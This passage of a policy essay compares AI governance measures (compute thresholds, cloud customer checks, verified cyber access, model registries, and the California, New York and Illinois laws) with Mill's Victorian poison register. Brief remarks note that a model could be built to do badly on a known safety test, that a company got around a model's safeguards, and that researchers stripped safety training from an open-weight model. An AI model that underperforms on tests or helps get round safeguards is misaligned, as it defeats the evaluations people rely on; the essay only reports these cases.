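On paper, the voluntary scheme burdens developers less than Mill's register burdened buyers, because a druggist's customer had to sign. But a developer with something to hide can stay out of it, as the Congressional Research Service also warns. The Service also mentions that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government can still block a model even when the scheme is voluntary.

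A mandatory capability trigger would raise other problems. Heim and Koessler point out that testers can evaluate a model only during or after training, that small changes in a test's wording can alter the results, and that a company could design a model to do badly on a known test. Keeping the tests secret makes cheating harder, but a developer could then not tell in advance whether the law applied to it and would have to submit every model to find out. For a small firm, that uncertainty could be a material impediment even if the form took five minutes.

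It is more workable to use compute to decide who must send a notice and test results to decide who must do more, because the burden at each stage is then proportional to the quality of the evidence behind it. A compute threshold is harder to set for biological models. At the speeds assumed earlier, a university with 300 chips would have crossed the 2023 order's threshold of 10^23 operations in about 11 days, using about $200,000 of compute. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute is a good indicator of risk in this field, where the quality of the data matters more, and they expect that a threshold there would cover many developers. A university laboratory might still be able to manage a short notice, but compulsory security reviews and outside testing could end its project.

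### Signs that a threshold is out of date

The cost of crossing a threshold is the easiest sign of when it needs revising. If a training run of 10^25 operations costs $20 million now, it will cost about $5 million in a little over four years at the same rate of improvement. Once ordinary start-ups or university departments can afford such a run, the threshold no longer exempts them from reporting, and the regulator has to raise it or require less of those who cross it.

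The European presumption that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk offers another way to check the threshold. If most developers who notify the Commission then show that their models pose no systemic risk, the threshold is probably too low. If the Commission repeatedly has to classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of their capabilities, the threshold is too high, or compute has become a poor filter. If both happen, moving the threshold probably will not help.

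Regulators should also look for training runs that finish just below the reporting threshold. A group of models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would suggest that developers are planning around the rule. Firms below the threshold do not send notices, so officials would have to rely on cloud providers or published estimates to find these runs.

Hooker would avoid some of this by having the threshold adjust automatically, for instance to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines several measures. That would stop the number of covered models from growing much faster than the industry. However, it would always cover some models, even in a year when none was dangerous, and a developer could not know whether its model was covered until it saw what its competitors had released. Heim and Koessler prefer a figure that officials can revise, and suggest reviewing it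 at least every couple of months. The European Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but it sets no timetable, and the figure in force is still 10^25.

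## Identifying the customers of cloud computing and restricted models

Reporting thresholds depend on developers to count their own computing honestly. Mill would have required the seller to keep the record, because a poisoner is unlikely to report himself. When a developer rents chips, the seller is the cloud provider, so a rule requiring providers to identify their customers would be the closest equivalent in AI policy to the druggist's register.

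### What a large customer would have to disclose

The scheme Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 applies to very few customers, only those whose total use approaches the computing used to train the leading models of the time. One of these was GPT-4, whose training cost $50 million by one estimate. Only a handful of models would have met the threshold then. Egan and Heim expected the number to grow and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly with the industry.

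A provider can't know at the start how much a customer will use, so Egan and Heim suggest warnings at points such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a customer rents the 10,000 chips from the earlier example, which performed 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in sixty days. The customer passes the 50 per cent warning on the seventeenth day, the 80 per cent warning on the twenty-seventh, and the threshold on the thirty-fourth. The provider has just over two weeks after the first warning to finish its checks, and Egan and Heim say it should cut off access if it hasn't finished by then.

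In practice the provider would usually know much earlier. Chips are scarce, so developers who need thousands of them have to ask in advance, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team, which already wants to know whether the buyer can pay.

Since the provider sees only chip-hours, its count could also be nearly three times too high in this example. Egan and Heim say that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the training itself. Together, these errors mean that a customer could reach the threshold by the provider's count when training its model had taken only a sixth, or even an eleventh, of that amount. This matters much more if the customer could be refused than if it only has to fill in some needless forms.

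Most of Mill's entries have a counterpart in the scheme:

| | Mill's poison register | Egan and Heim's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Exact time of the sale | Running total of use, with warnings before the threshold |
| Identity | Buyer's name and address | Company's name, registration, office, directors and board; names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of its owners and key staff |
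| Quality and quantity | Exact quality and quantity sold | Type of chip and chip-hours, converted into FLOP |
| Stated purpose | Buyer's answer when asked | General description of the project, compared with the pattern of use |
| Witness | A third person, if there is no prescription | None, but the provider checks official registries |
| Report to government | None | Customers who match a "high-risk" profile |

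The identity entry requires far more information than Mill did. Egan and Heim say that companies already have these details because their banks require them. Egan and Heim count as an owner anyone who holds at least a quarter of the company or exercises substantial control over it.

An official registry is a weaker safeguard than Mill's witness in one respect. It can show that a company exists but not that the person placing the order acts for it, which a witness who knew the buyer could confirm.

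The purpose entry could be more useful than Mill's, because a cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses and how they are connected, while a druggist never saw what happened to the arsenic. A customer who claims to be running a finished model but orders thousands of tightly linked chips may be training a new one. Egan and Heim admit that such clues are limited. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data, and many customers would object to a provider that did look.

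The provider would keep the records of ordinary customers, much as the shop kept its arsenic entries. It would report customers who matched the high-risk profile to a new unit in the Commerce Department. Egan and Heim's suggested signs include a name on an American sanctions or export list, funding from an unclear source, and a request for much more computing than the leading models need. Another possible sign, which many honest scientists would also match, is a director or senior manager with a current post at a research institution in a "country of concern".

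### The proposal of 2024

American officials were planning customer checks for cloud services before anyone applied the idea to AI. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, with the aim of combating cyberattacks. The order covered "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out basic computing resources such as servers and storage.

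The department published its proposal three years later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). By then President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had given it a second purpose, as the National Law Review (2024) explains. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report the use of their services for large AI training runs. The proposal combined this register with a power to ban. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the Secretary of Commerce could have granted exemptions, but could also have imposed prohibitions and conditions on customers from certain foreign jurisdictions.

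Lawyers who advised technology companies objected to the proposal's breadth. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, called the requirements potentially burdensome and the definition of the services "expansive". The definition covered content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to their readers, and the services that translate web addresses into numbers, neither of which is used to train AI models. The training reports were meant for a few large customers, but the identity checks would have applied even to a foreign shopkeeper with a small website.

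Before the proposal appeared, Egan and Heim had suggested limiting this problem by having providers make light checks on every account under the 2021 order and full checks only on accounts above a high threshold of computing. This would have reduced the burden on providers, who fill the role of Mill's shopkeeper, but not removed it.

The department took comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, one of the two orders on which the proposal was based.

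### Chinese customers and data centres abroad

By then most of the concern was about China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent time on the same chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, as data centres there served Chinese customers. These rentals looked lawful for a long time. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

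Two bills in Congress address the gap. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control cloud access to chips as it controls the chips themselves. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, the House has passed it, but the Senate had not by mid-November 2026. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, is much milder. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) says it would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Because reporting would be optional, the bill creates no register in Mill's sense. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

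The administration acted without waiting for either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It regulates the sale of chips to data centres outside the United States rather than regulating rentals directly.

Suppose an American company wants to sell servers to a data centre in Japan. It needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. To show that it doesn't know this, the seller has to obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including who owns the customers. If the data centre declines to supply them, the seller is presumed to have known, unless it can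 resolve the doubt before the sale. This presumption goes further than Bentham, who would have treated a missing record as a ground for suspicion.

The duty also continues after the sale. A data centre that later takes on such a customer needs its own licence, and a data centre that was already serving such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Regulators are thus using the threat of refusing future sales to try to control how data centres use chips that are already abroad.

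The rule counts how much processing capacity customers can use at once, whereas Egan and Heim would add up a customer's use over time. According to the National Law Review, 758 Nvidia H100 chips would exceed the limit. Running at 35 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would need about 14 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the European reporting threshold. The limit is therefore strict by comparison, as one might expect of a rule meant to deny computing to a rival state. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products or videos, if the customer uses the computing for nothing else.

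For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the rule requires a licence for almost any sale of advanced chips. But a buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States does not need one, as long as the seller files a monthly report. An American firm in Singapore can therefore buy chips without the licence that a German firm there would need. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the report must contain, including the parties and their parent companies, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. This is very nearly Mill's register, except that it does not require a stated purpose or a witness.

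The rule is contentious partly because the bureau now argues that its 2023 regulations already prohibited some of these arrangements, which is hard to reconcile with its own earlier advice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "significant but contestable". By contrast, a Victorian druggist could look up what the Arsenic Act required before making a sale.

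The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. Other sanctions and export controls still apply to them, but without the 2024 proposal, a domestic provider seems to have no general duty to identify its customers. By contrast, an American supplier selling to Japan has to ask about its customer's customers.

### Ways round a customer check

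Banks have had to identify customers and report suspicious ones for decades, and their experience suggests how customers would evade similar rules for cloud computing. When the law made banks report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers began to split their payments across accounts or days. This is called structuring, and it is now a crime in itself. A developer could avoid a reporting threshold for computing power in much the same way, by splitting a training run among cloud providers.

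Egan and Heim's main remedy is for providers to share information. Competitors who exchange customer lists may breach American competition law, so Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance or Congress to protect the exchange. They also point to private set intersection, which lets two providers find out which customers appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. The providers could then add up the computing used by each shared customer, much as the linked pharmacy logbooks were used to add up purchases of cold medicine.

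The matching technique fails if a customer uses a different name with each provider. Shell companies, which do little business and hide the people behind them, make this easy. In 2023, Egan and Heim hoped that a new American requirement for companies to declare their real owners would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury dropped it for companies formed in the United States. Egan and Heim also suggested that officials investigate some customers directly, which is realistic if only a few dozen customers pass the threshold, but not if millions do.

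A company with its own data centre has no provider to check it, just as nobody asks a druggist who poisons somebody from his own stock what the arsenic is for. Egan and Heim would consider extending the scheme so that large technology companies monitor and record their own use, but the government would then be relying on the company's honesty again. The government would do better to require a report from the developer, as the European threshold does, and to use providers' records to check the reports of developers who rent computing power.

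Customers can also go to providers in countries without checks. To prevent this, Egan and Heim proposed agreeing common standards with allies, through a body like the one that sets international rules against money laundering, and if necessary threatening to withhold chips from countries that refused. The November 2026 rule includes the threat but not the common standards. It can affect any data centre that depends on American technology, in any country, but a provider with chips from another source has less reason to comply.

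None of these remedies works if providers don't want to find anything. A cloud company earns money from a large customer and loses that income if a check drives the customer away. American banks had the same incentive, and many ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, while regulators didn't enforce the law. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Parliament also neglected enforcement in 1851, when it gave nobody the job of inspecting the arsenic books. Egan and Heim recommend substantial fines from the start, and perhaps rewards for employees who report their company.

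### Checking only foreign customers

The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal concern foreign customers, but a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking. A hacker abroad can claim to be American, so a provider that doesn't want to rely on customers' claims has to demand documents from Americans too. A rule meant for foreigners can therefore end up burdening nearly everybody who opens an account.

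Identifying only foreign customers burdens a very large group because of a few offenders, as the proposal to sell arsenic only to men would have done. It would also miss an American who rents servers to run a fraud.

A better argument for treating foreigners differently is that American police can get a court order to search a suspect's home in Ohio but have much less power to investigate a suspect in another country. A record of the foreign suspect's identity would therefore be more useful. But Mill expected his register to deter people by making them fear being caught and convicted. An entry in a provider's files would do little to deter someone whom American courts will never reach. It would mostly help officials cut off his service, and would then prepare the way for a ban.

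The 2026 rule is easier to defend on this point because it concerns only companies that rent a great deal of computing, not individuals. A data centre in Thailand might need a licence to serve even an honest customer, such as a Chinese carmaker training driving software, and officials would decide each application case by case. But the rule is part of a contest between states, which Mill's argument does not cover.

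### Cost and mistaken suspicion

Most of the evidence on cost comes from banking. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. The American agency that enforces the rules was due to receive another $229 million in the 2024 budget. Banks have to check ordinary account holders as well as big companies, so these figures are a better guide to the cost of checking every cloud customer than to the cost of checking only the largest. Egan and Heim expect their scheme to cost little because it would involve few providers and customers, but they do not estimate the amount.

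By Mill's standard, a check can be a material impediment to a small customer but not to a large one. Suppose a check costs $20 for an individual and $50,000 for a company with a complicated ownership structure. The company in the sixty-day example spent $36 million on chips, so the check would add less than 0.2 per cent to its bill. A student who rents one chip for four hours at $2.50 an hour pays $10, so the check would triple the price.

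There is less evidence on accuracy. Egan and Heim don't estimate how often a high-risk profile would match an honest customer, and nobody has run their scheme. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 large customers, five have criminal plans. If the profile catches four of the five and wrongly matches 5 per cent of the others, officials receive about 54 reports, of which about 50 concern honest companies. An official could look into 54 companies in a few months and clear most of them. If a match meant automatic refusal, about 50 honest companies would lose their computing so that the provider could stop four with criminal plans.

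### Verified access to restricted models

Companies that develop AI models have introduced their own customer checks because some requests are equally useful to attackers and defenders. A security tester may ask a model to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it, to prove that the flaw needs fixing. A criminal may ask for the same thing. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy* that restricting offensive capabilities may also degrade beneficial ones. A model that treats all such requests alike must either refuse the tester or help the criminal.

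OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by restricting what most users can do and relaxing the restrictions for people they have vetted. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity online and companies request access for a whole team. Researchers who wanted more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme. In April Anthropic started a more selective programme, Project Glasswing, which gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a group of large technology companies and several dozen other organisations that maintain important software. Later that month it opened a Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals could apply for fewer restrictions on Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale.

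Both companies have also made exceptions in biology, where filters that block questions about making a pathogen more dangerous can block a vaccine researcher's questions too.

In Mill's terms, most of these arrangements are licences, because the provider can turn an applicant down. OpenAI's identity check for individuals is closest to a register, at least if everyone who proves their identity is approved. Project Glasswing is clearly a narrow licence, since Anthropic chose most of the participants itself. A company that vouches for its whole team acts rather like the doctor in Mill's scheme, whose prescription meant the buyer did not need a witness.

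A refused applicant can still use the ordinary model, so verified access is milder than the medical certificate Mill rejected, which would have left a farmer with no arsenic. The European rules on hydrogen peroxide are a closer comparison, since anyone can buy the weak solution and only the strong one needs permission. How much an honest user loses depends on how much the ordinary model refuses. A student who wants to understand a famous computer virus may never notice the restriction, but a freelance tester whose competitors have all been approved could lose work.

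Mill was mainly concerned with compulsion, and a druggist who declines to serve a customer compels nobody, since the customer can try another shop. He also defended people's right to avoid someone they think badly of. On this view, a company may choose its customers, so Nvidia was free to decide to stop selling to buyers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, a decision NDTV Profit also reports.

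That defence is weaker when there are few sellers. If only two or three companies have models that can do the work, and all of them refuse the same person, he is almost as badly off as if the state had refused him. Mill warned in the opening chapter of *On Liberty* that society can oppress people without passing a law. An applicant turned down by a government office can usually demand a reason and appeal, but a company need not offer either unless its contract or some other law requires it. A company may also have a commercial motive for refusing, for instance if the applicant sells a competing security product. Victorian pharmacists had a similar interest in deciding who could be trusted with poison.

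Company decisions are not entirely separate from government decisions either, since the Trump administration has already made Anthropic suspend access to one model. A company that expects such an order may refuse applicants it has doubts about in advance, and those applicants would have no official decision to challenge.

However, a company's refusal is easier to reverse than a law, and it applies only to that company's customers. A rejected tester can sometimes use another company's model, or an open-weight model that is a few months behind. Criminals can sometimes do the same, which limits how much the refusal achieves.

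There seem to be no public figures for how many honest applicants these programmes reject, how long a decision takes, or how many approved users go on to misuse their access. Companies could publish some figures without revealing anything about individuals, such as the number of applications, refusals and successful appeals. They could also let an outside auditor submit genuine and false applications to see which ones pass. If the false applicants usually passed and the genuine freelancers usually failed, the programme would be keeping out people whom Mill's register was designed to let through.

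## Registering AI models and their developers

Customer checks record who uses computing power or a model, while a model registry records who made the model and some facts about it. Mill's register had no entry for who refined the arsenic, because the concern was murder by the buyer.

### What a list of makers can do

A register of AI developers helps the police catch someone who misuses a model only if the developer keeps records of its users. Suppose a fraudster uses a model to write thousands of convincing letters to pensioners. His name won't be in the register, but if the police can work out which model he used, they can look up its developer there, and the developer's account records may contain his name.

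A model register is more useful against the developer. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, compare it to company registration, under which a firm has to name someone who will accept legal papers on its behalf, so that anyone who wants to sue knows where to send them. If the developer also files its test results before release, a court can later see what the developer knew at that time. These records are still what Bentham called preappointed evidence, but they would mostly help to prove carelessness.

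Mill's register also deters a would-be poisoner because it might identify him, but the large companies that make products like ChatGPT are already publicly known. Registration might still make a company more careful, because a false statement on an official form is easier to prove than a reckless decision.

A duty on the maker also raises fewer concerns about liberty than a duty on the buyer, because Mill allowed society to regulate sellers much more freely than buyers. But that distinction does not fit a researcher who gives a model away.

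### What the proposals would put on file

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) made the first detailed American proposal in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They complained that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. Under their plan, anyone who developed a model above a capability threshold slightly higher than GPT-4 would confidentially describe its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the model or the data. Deploying or using an unregistered model above the threshold would be illegal.

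Hadfield and colleagues expect registration to separate companies that follow rules from those that avoid them, and think the latter would deserve a closer look. Bentham treated a missing formality in much the same way. But an official can notice a missing entry only if something else, such as a product on sale or a cloud provider's records, shows that the model exists.

Hadfield also worked on the 2024 report by McKernon and colleagues, so the report develops the same idea in more detail and is not an independent second opinion. It proposes requiring registration before a model's public release, because earlier entries would be less reliable and developers train many versions that they never release. The report acknowledges that a model can do harm before release, for instance if somebody steals it, and favors having governments require earlier filing in the long run, as they do for clinical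 trials and pesticides.

The entry would include the company's legal name, address and emergency contact, the number of parameters, the computing used in training (accurate to within 10 per cent), and the amount and types of training data. It would also describe the model's general design, the hardware, the security measures, any test results, and how the developer watches for misuse after release. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year.

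To save paperwork, developers could group similar versions into a "family". A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum in size, computing, data or dangerous capability by some margin. The report suggests 20 per cent. If the largest version so far took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, one that took 2.3 × 10^26 would only need to be listed by name, but one that took 2.5 × 10^26 would need a full entry.

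This rule has a loophole much like the one buyers of cold medicine found. Three successive increases of 15 per cent would make the largest version about 50 per cent bigger than the first without triggering a full entry, unless the family's time limit of two or three years ran out first. Regulators could prevent this by measuring each increase from the last full entry.

A developer that did not register would pay a fine set as a percentage of its turnover, but McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on its customers to enforce registration. Businesses would have to check that the models they used were listed in a public database, and could be fined if they did not. McKernon and colleagues expect phone makers and search engines to demand proof of registration, so an unregistered developer would lose its biggest buyers. They don't expect officials to prosecute ordinary members of the public.

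That could hurt people who have done nothing wrong. A small firm that built a booking service on a model might have to switch it off because the developer missed a deadline. Under the Arsenic Act, by contrast, a farmer committed no offence if the grocer who sold him arsenic kept poor records.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Some American states have acted, though Congress has not. Illinois has adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds as California and New York, so all three define "large" developers as those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

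California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, has no registration requirement. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the most serious risks. They must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

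New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) on 27 March 2026. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the state opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. They must then report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours to the police or a similar authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months they must also summarise the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, a requirement that partly covers harm that can happen before a model is released.

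The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires only a short registration statement, which gives the developer's names, addresses, three contacts and owners. A private company has to list everyone who holds 5 per cent or more, including former holders from the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of at least 50 per cent, and many such companies have no owner that large. The required items don't include the names of the developer's models, though the office may ask for more information. The statement is valid for two years unless something material changes, and the state publishes the list of developers without their contact details.

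A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. Other breaches of the act carry penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences, so the registration fine is not the main reason to comply.

Illinois copied most of this in SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires large developers to file nearly the same statement from 1 January 2027, but they must renew it every year. The daily fine and the penalties for other breaches match New York's.

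Illinois's law differs most from New York's and California's in requiring audits by independent experts. From 2028, a large developer must hire one each year to check whether it has complied with the law's safety requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor may not own a stake in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result.

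An auditor does the kind of checking that the Arsenic Act assigned to no one, but the developer chooses the auditor. Even if the fee is fixed, an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has some reason to be lenient.

All three states mostly regulate companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommended this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Companies are easier to register than models because there are few of them and they change slowly, while the number of models keeps growing. But a list of companies that leaves out their models would be little help to a detective who has found a model on a suspect's computer. He would have to search the reports that developers publish on their websites when they release a model.

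### Where officials can refuse or delay

New York and Illinois both bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the developer meets it by filing the form and paying its share of the office's costs, without having to wait for an answer. Similarly, under the Arsenic Act a grocer could not lawfully sell arsenic without making an entry, but nobody had to approve the entry.

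An official could still call a statement incomplete. Under both laws the state can fine the developer only after notice and a hearing, so a dispute over the statement would not by itself stop a release.

| Scheme | When the developer files | Can officials refuse or delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues, proposal | Before deployment | They can strike a model off |
| McKernon and colleagues, proposal | Before public release, then twice a year | No |
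| California, SB 53 | No registration | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Before operating, then every two years | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Before operating, then every year | No |
| China, public chatbots | Before launch | Yes, in practice |

The 2023 proposal is harder to classify as a register or a licence than the state laws. Officials could remove a model from the registry for "inadequate or deceptive" disclosure, and nobody could then lawfully use it. If they could do this only for deceptive disclosure, the scheme would be a register with a severe penalty. But because they could also do it for "inadequate" disclosure, an agency that disliked a model could keep asking for better paperwork, which would in effect make registration a licence it could withdraw at any time. Mill accepted a revocable licence for publicans, but the grounds for withdrawing it were crimes on the premises.

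China's system began as something close to a register. McKernon and colleagues describe rules from 2021, since expanded, that require providers of certain algorithms to file their name, the field of use and a self-assessment within 10 days of launch, so the filing cannot delay the launch. China has treated chatbots for the general public more strictly. When its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to everyone only after the authorities had cleared them. A company that has to wait for clearance needs a licence, even if the law calls the procedure a filing.

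The Chinese system is also further from Mill than any American scheme because of its purpose. McKernon and colleagues say it exists mainly to manage AI's effect on public opinion. Mill recommended his poison register to help solve murders, and he argued in the longest chapter of *On Liberty* that governments should not control opinion.

A register can also become a licence. The New York office can make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the governor has said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". McKernon and colleagues say their registry is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Yet they list licences, compulsory on-off switches and limits on who may use powerful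 models among the measures a registry would make possible. Mill's worry about preventive power applies to these measures, although a legislature might have good reasons to adopt some of them.

The federal government has shown that it can stop a model without a registry. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the think tank Third Way that argues for compulsory testing, says officials had not found Fable 5 riskier than other models. Another company had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told people in the administration who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

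Third Way concludes that the government should test powerful models before release under a mandatory system. This partly answers Mill's objection to the doctor's certificate, because a government that can already suspend a model overnight is less arbitrary if it has to follow published rules. That is a strong reason to write rules for suspensions, but a weaker one for making every developer wait for a test, particularly as Third Way itself says that the responsible federal centre, with a budget of $15 million, cannot reliably assess models now. The centre's staff shortage would also delay companies' releases.

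### Safety documents as labels

In AI law, the counterparts of Mill's warning label are the safety framework and the transparency report that a developer publishes with each new model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California require identical versions of both, so a developer can use the same documents in both states.

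A person about to open a bottle of poison sees the label, but hardly anyone who asks a chatbot for a recipe will first read a long document about the company's internal governance. Someone who reads a poison label is also protecting himself or his household, whereas the dangers described in a safety framework mostly threaten people who may never use the model. Those people would have to rely on someone else to read the framework.

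New York has begun to appoint such readers. The state office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help the office review frameworks. In November 2026 the attorney general set up a unit to lead her office's enforcement of the act.

Employees may be the best readers because they know whether the company does what the document claims. Illinois protects employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to complain internally. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that the New York attorney general has encouraged AI workers to come forward.

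Illinois also punishes a large developer that breaks its own framework. This gives a company a reason to follow its framework, but also a reason to promise little in it. A promise such as "We will consider appropriate safeguards" is very hard to break, so an auditor who checks compliance with it will find little. Mill's label did not have this problem because the seller had to use the word "poison".

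Developers also need not say in their risk summaries whether a model could help one person poison another, the crime Mill had in mind. The summaries cover "catastrophic risk," which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill that became the law, defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

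The bill's list of reportable incidents is narrow as well. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and by then the thief may have passed the file to others. Under a similar rule for poisons, a druggist would have to report stolen arsenic only after it had injured or killed someone.

### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights has the same practical effect as that theft, except that the developer intends it. There is also no sale at which to record a name.

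Customer checks on computing would also catch few users of such a model. A model with a trillion parameters, the size at which the 2024 proposal would require registration, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Thirteen H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, could store all of it and would cost about $33 an hour to rent, at $2.50 per chip. The American chip rule of November 2026 begins to apply at 758 of these chips.

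The law can still impose duties on a developer that publishes its model's weights. The Illinois bill defines "deploy" to include letting other people copy or modify a model, so a developer has to publish its transparency report by the time it releases the weights. The bill makes an exception for models shared mainly for research, which a developer might try to stretch to cover a public download.

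With a register of publishers, people who discover a fault in a model would know whom to tell. The publisher could then withdraw the file from its site and issue a corrected version, although it could not recall existing copies. The register could also store a fingerprint of each model, a short code calculated from the file, so that police who found a copy could identify it. Any further training would change the code, so a careful criminal could retrain the model to hide its origin. The publisher's test results would remain on file for a court, even if others had since copied the model.

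Registering models and their developers does not identify the user, which was the purpose of Mill's register. A ban on using unregistered models would not help either, because someone planning a crime, unlike a hospital, would not check the list and obey it.

The best argument for a licence in this case is that nobody can control the model after release. The government could suspend Fable 5 because Anthropic ran the model and could cut people off. The same order would have almost no effect on a model stored on thousands of private computers, so officials who want to refuse a licence have to do so before publication. McKernon and colleagues expect open models to face heavier rules in some countries for this reason. They cite BadLlama, an experiment in which researchers easily removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models.

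Supporters of open models reply that outsiders can examine them for faults, and that publication keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. Experts disagree about whether open models should face heavier or lighter rules, and the European Union exempts many of them from duties that commercial systems must meet. Regulators can require developers to report whether a model's weights are public without taking a side in this dispute. They would have to take a side if they required permission to publish the weights, and that requirement would stop honest researchers as well as criminals.

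### Small developers and anonymous publishers

Open-source developers also object to registration, partly because of its cost. The cost objection is currently weak against the state laws, because training a model past 10^26 operations costs nearly $200 million at the prices used earlier, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations. Analysts project that about 30 models will do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so smaller organisations may train such models later.

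A developer that crossed the threshold with less than $500 million in revenue would still not have to register. It would have to report critical incidents and publish a short transparency report listing the model's release date, languages, intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Many publishers already put most of this on the model's download page, and the Illinois bill accepts a document of that kind.

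People who adapt somebody else's open model have more reason to worry. In Illinois, the computing that counts towards the threshold includes the original training run and any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a student downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and spends $50 adapting it to Welsh, she probably has not developed a frontier model, because a frontier developer is someone who uses that much computing and she used almost none. But the law can also be read to mean that she has, and adding a sentence to it would remove the doubt.

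The objection is stronger against the 2024 proposal, which would also cover models trained with only 10^23 operations if their training data came mainly from fields such as biology or cybersecurity. A run of that size costs about $200,000, which a university laboratory can afford. Filling in the entry might take the laboratory a few days, and updating it twice a year would take a little longer, so few laboratories would abandon a project over it. But the burden would grow quickly if a legislature later added outside audits to the same list.

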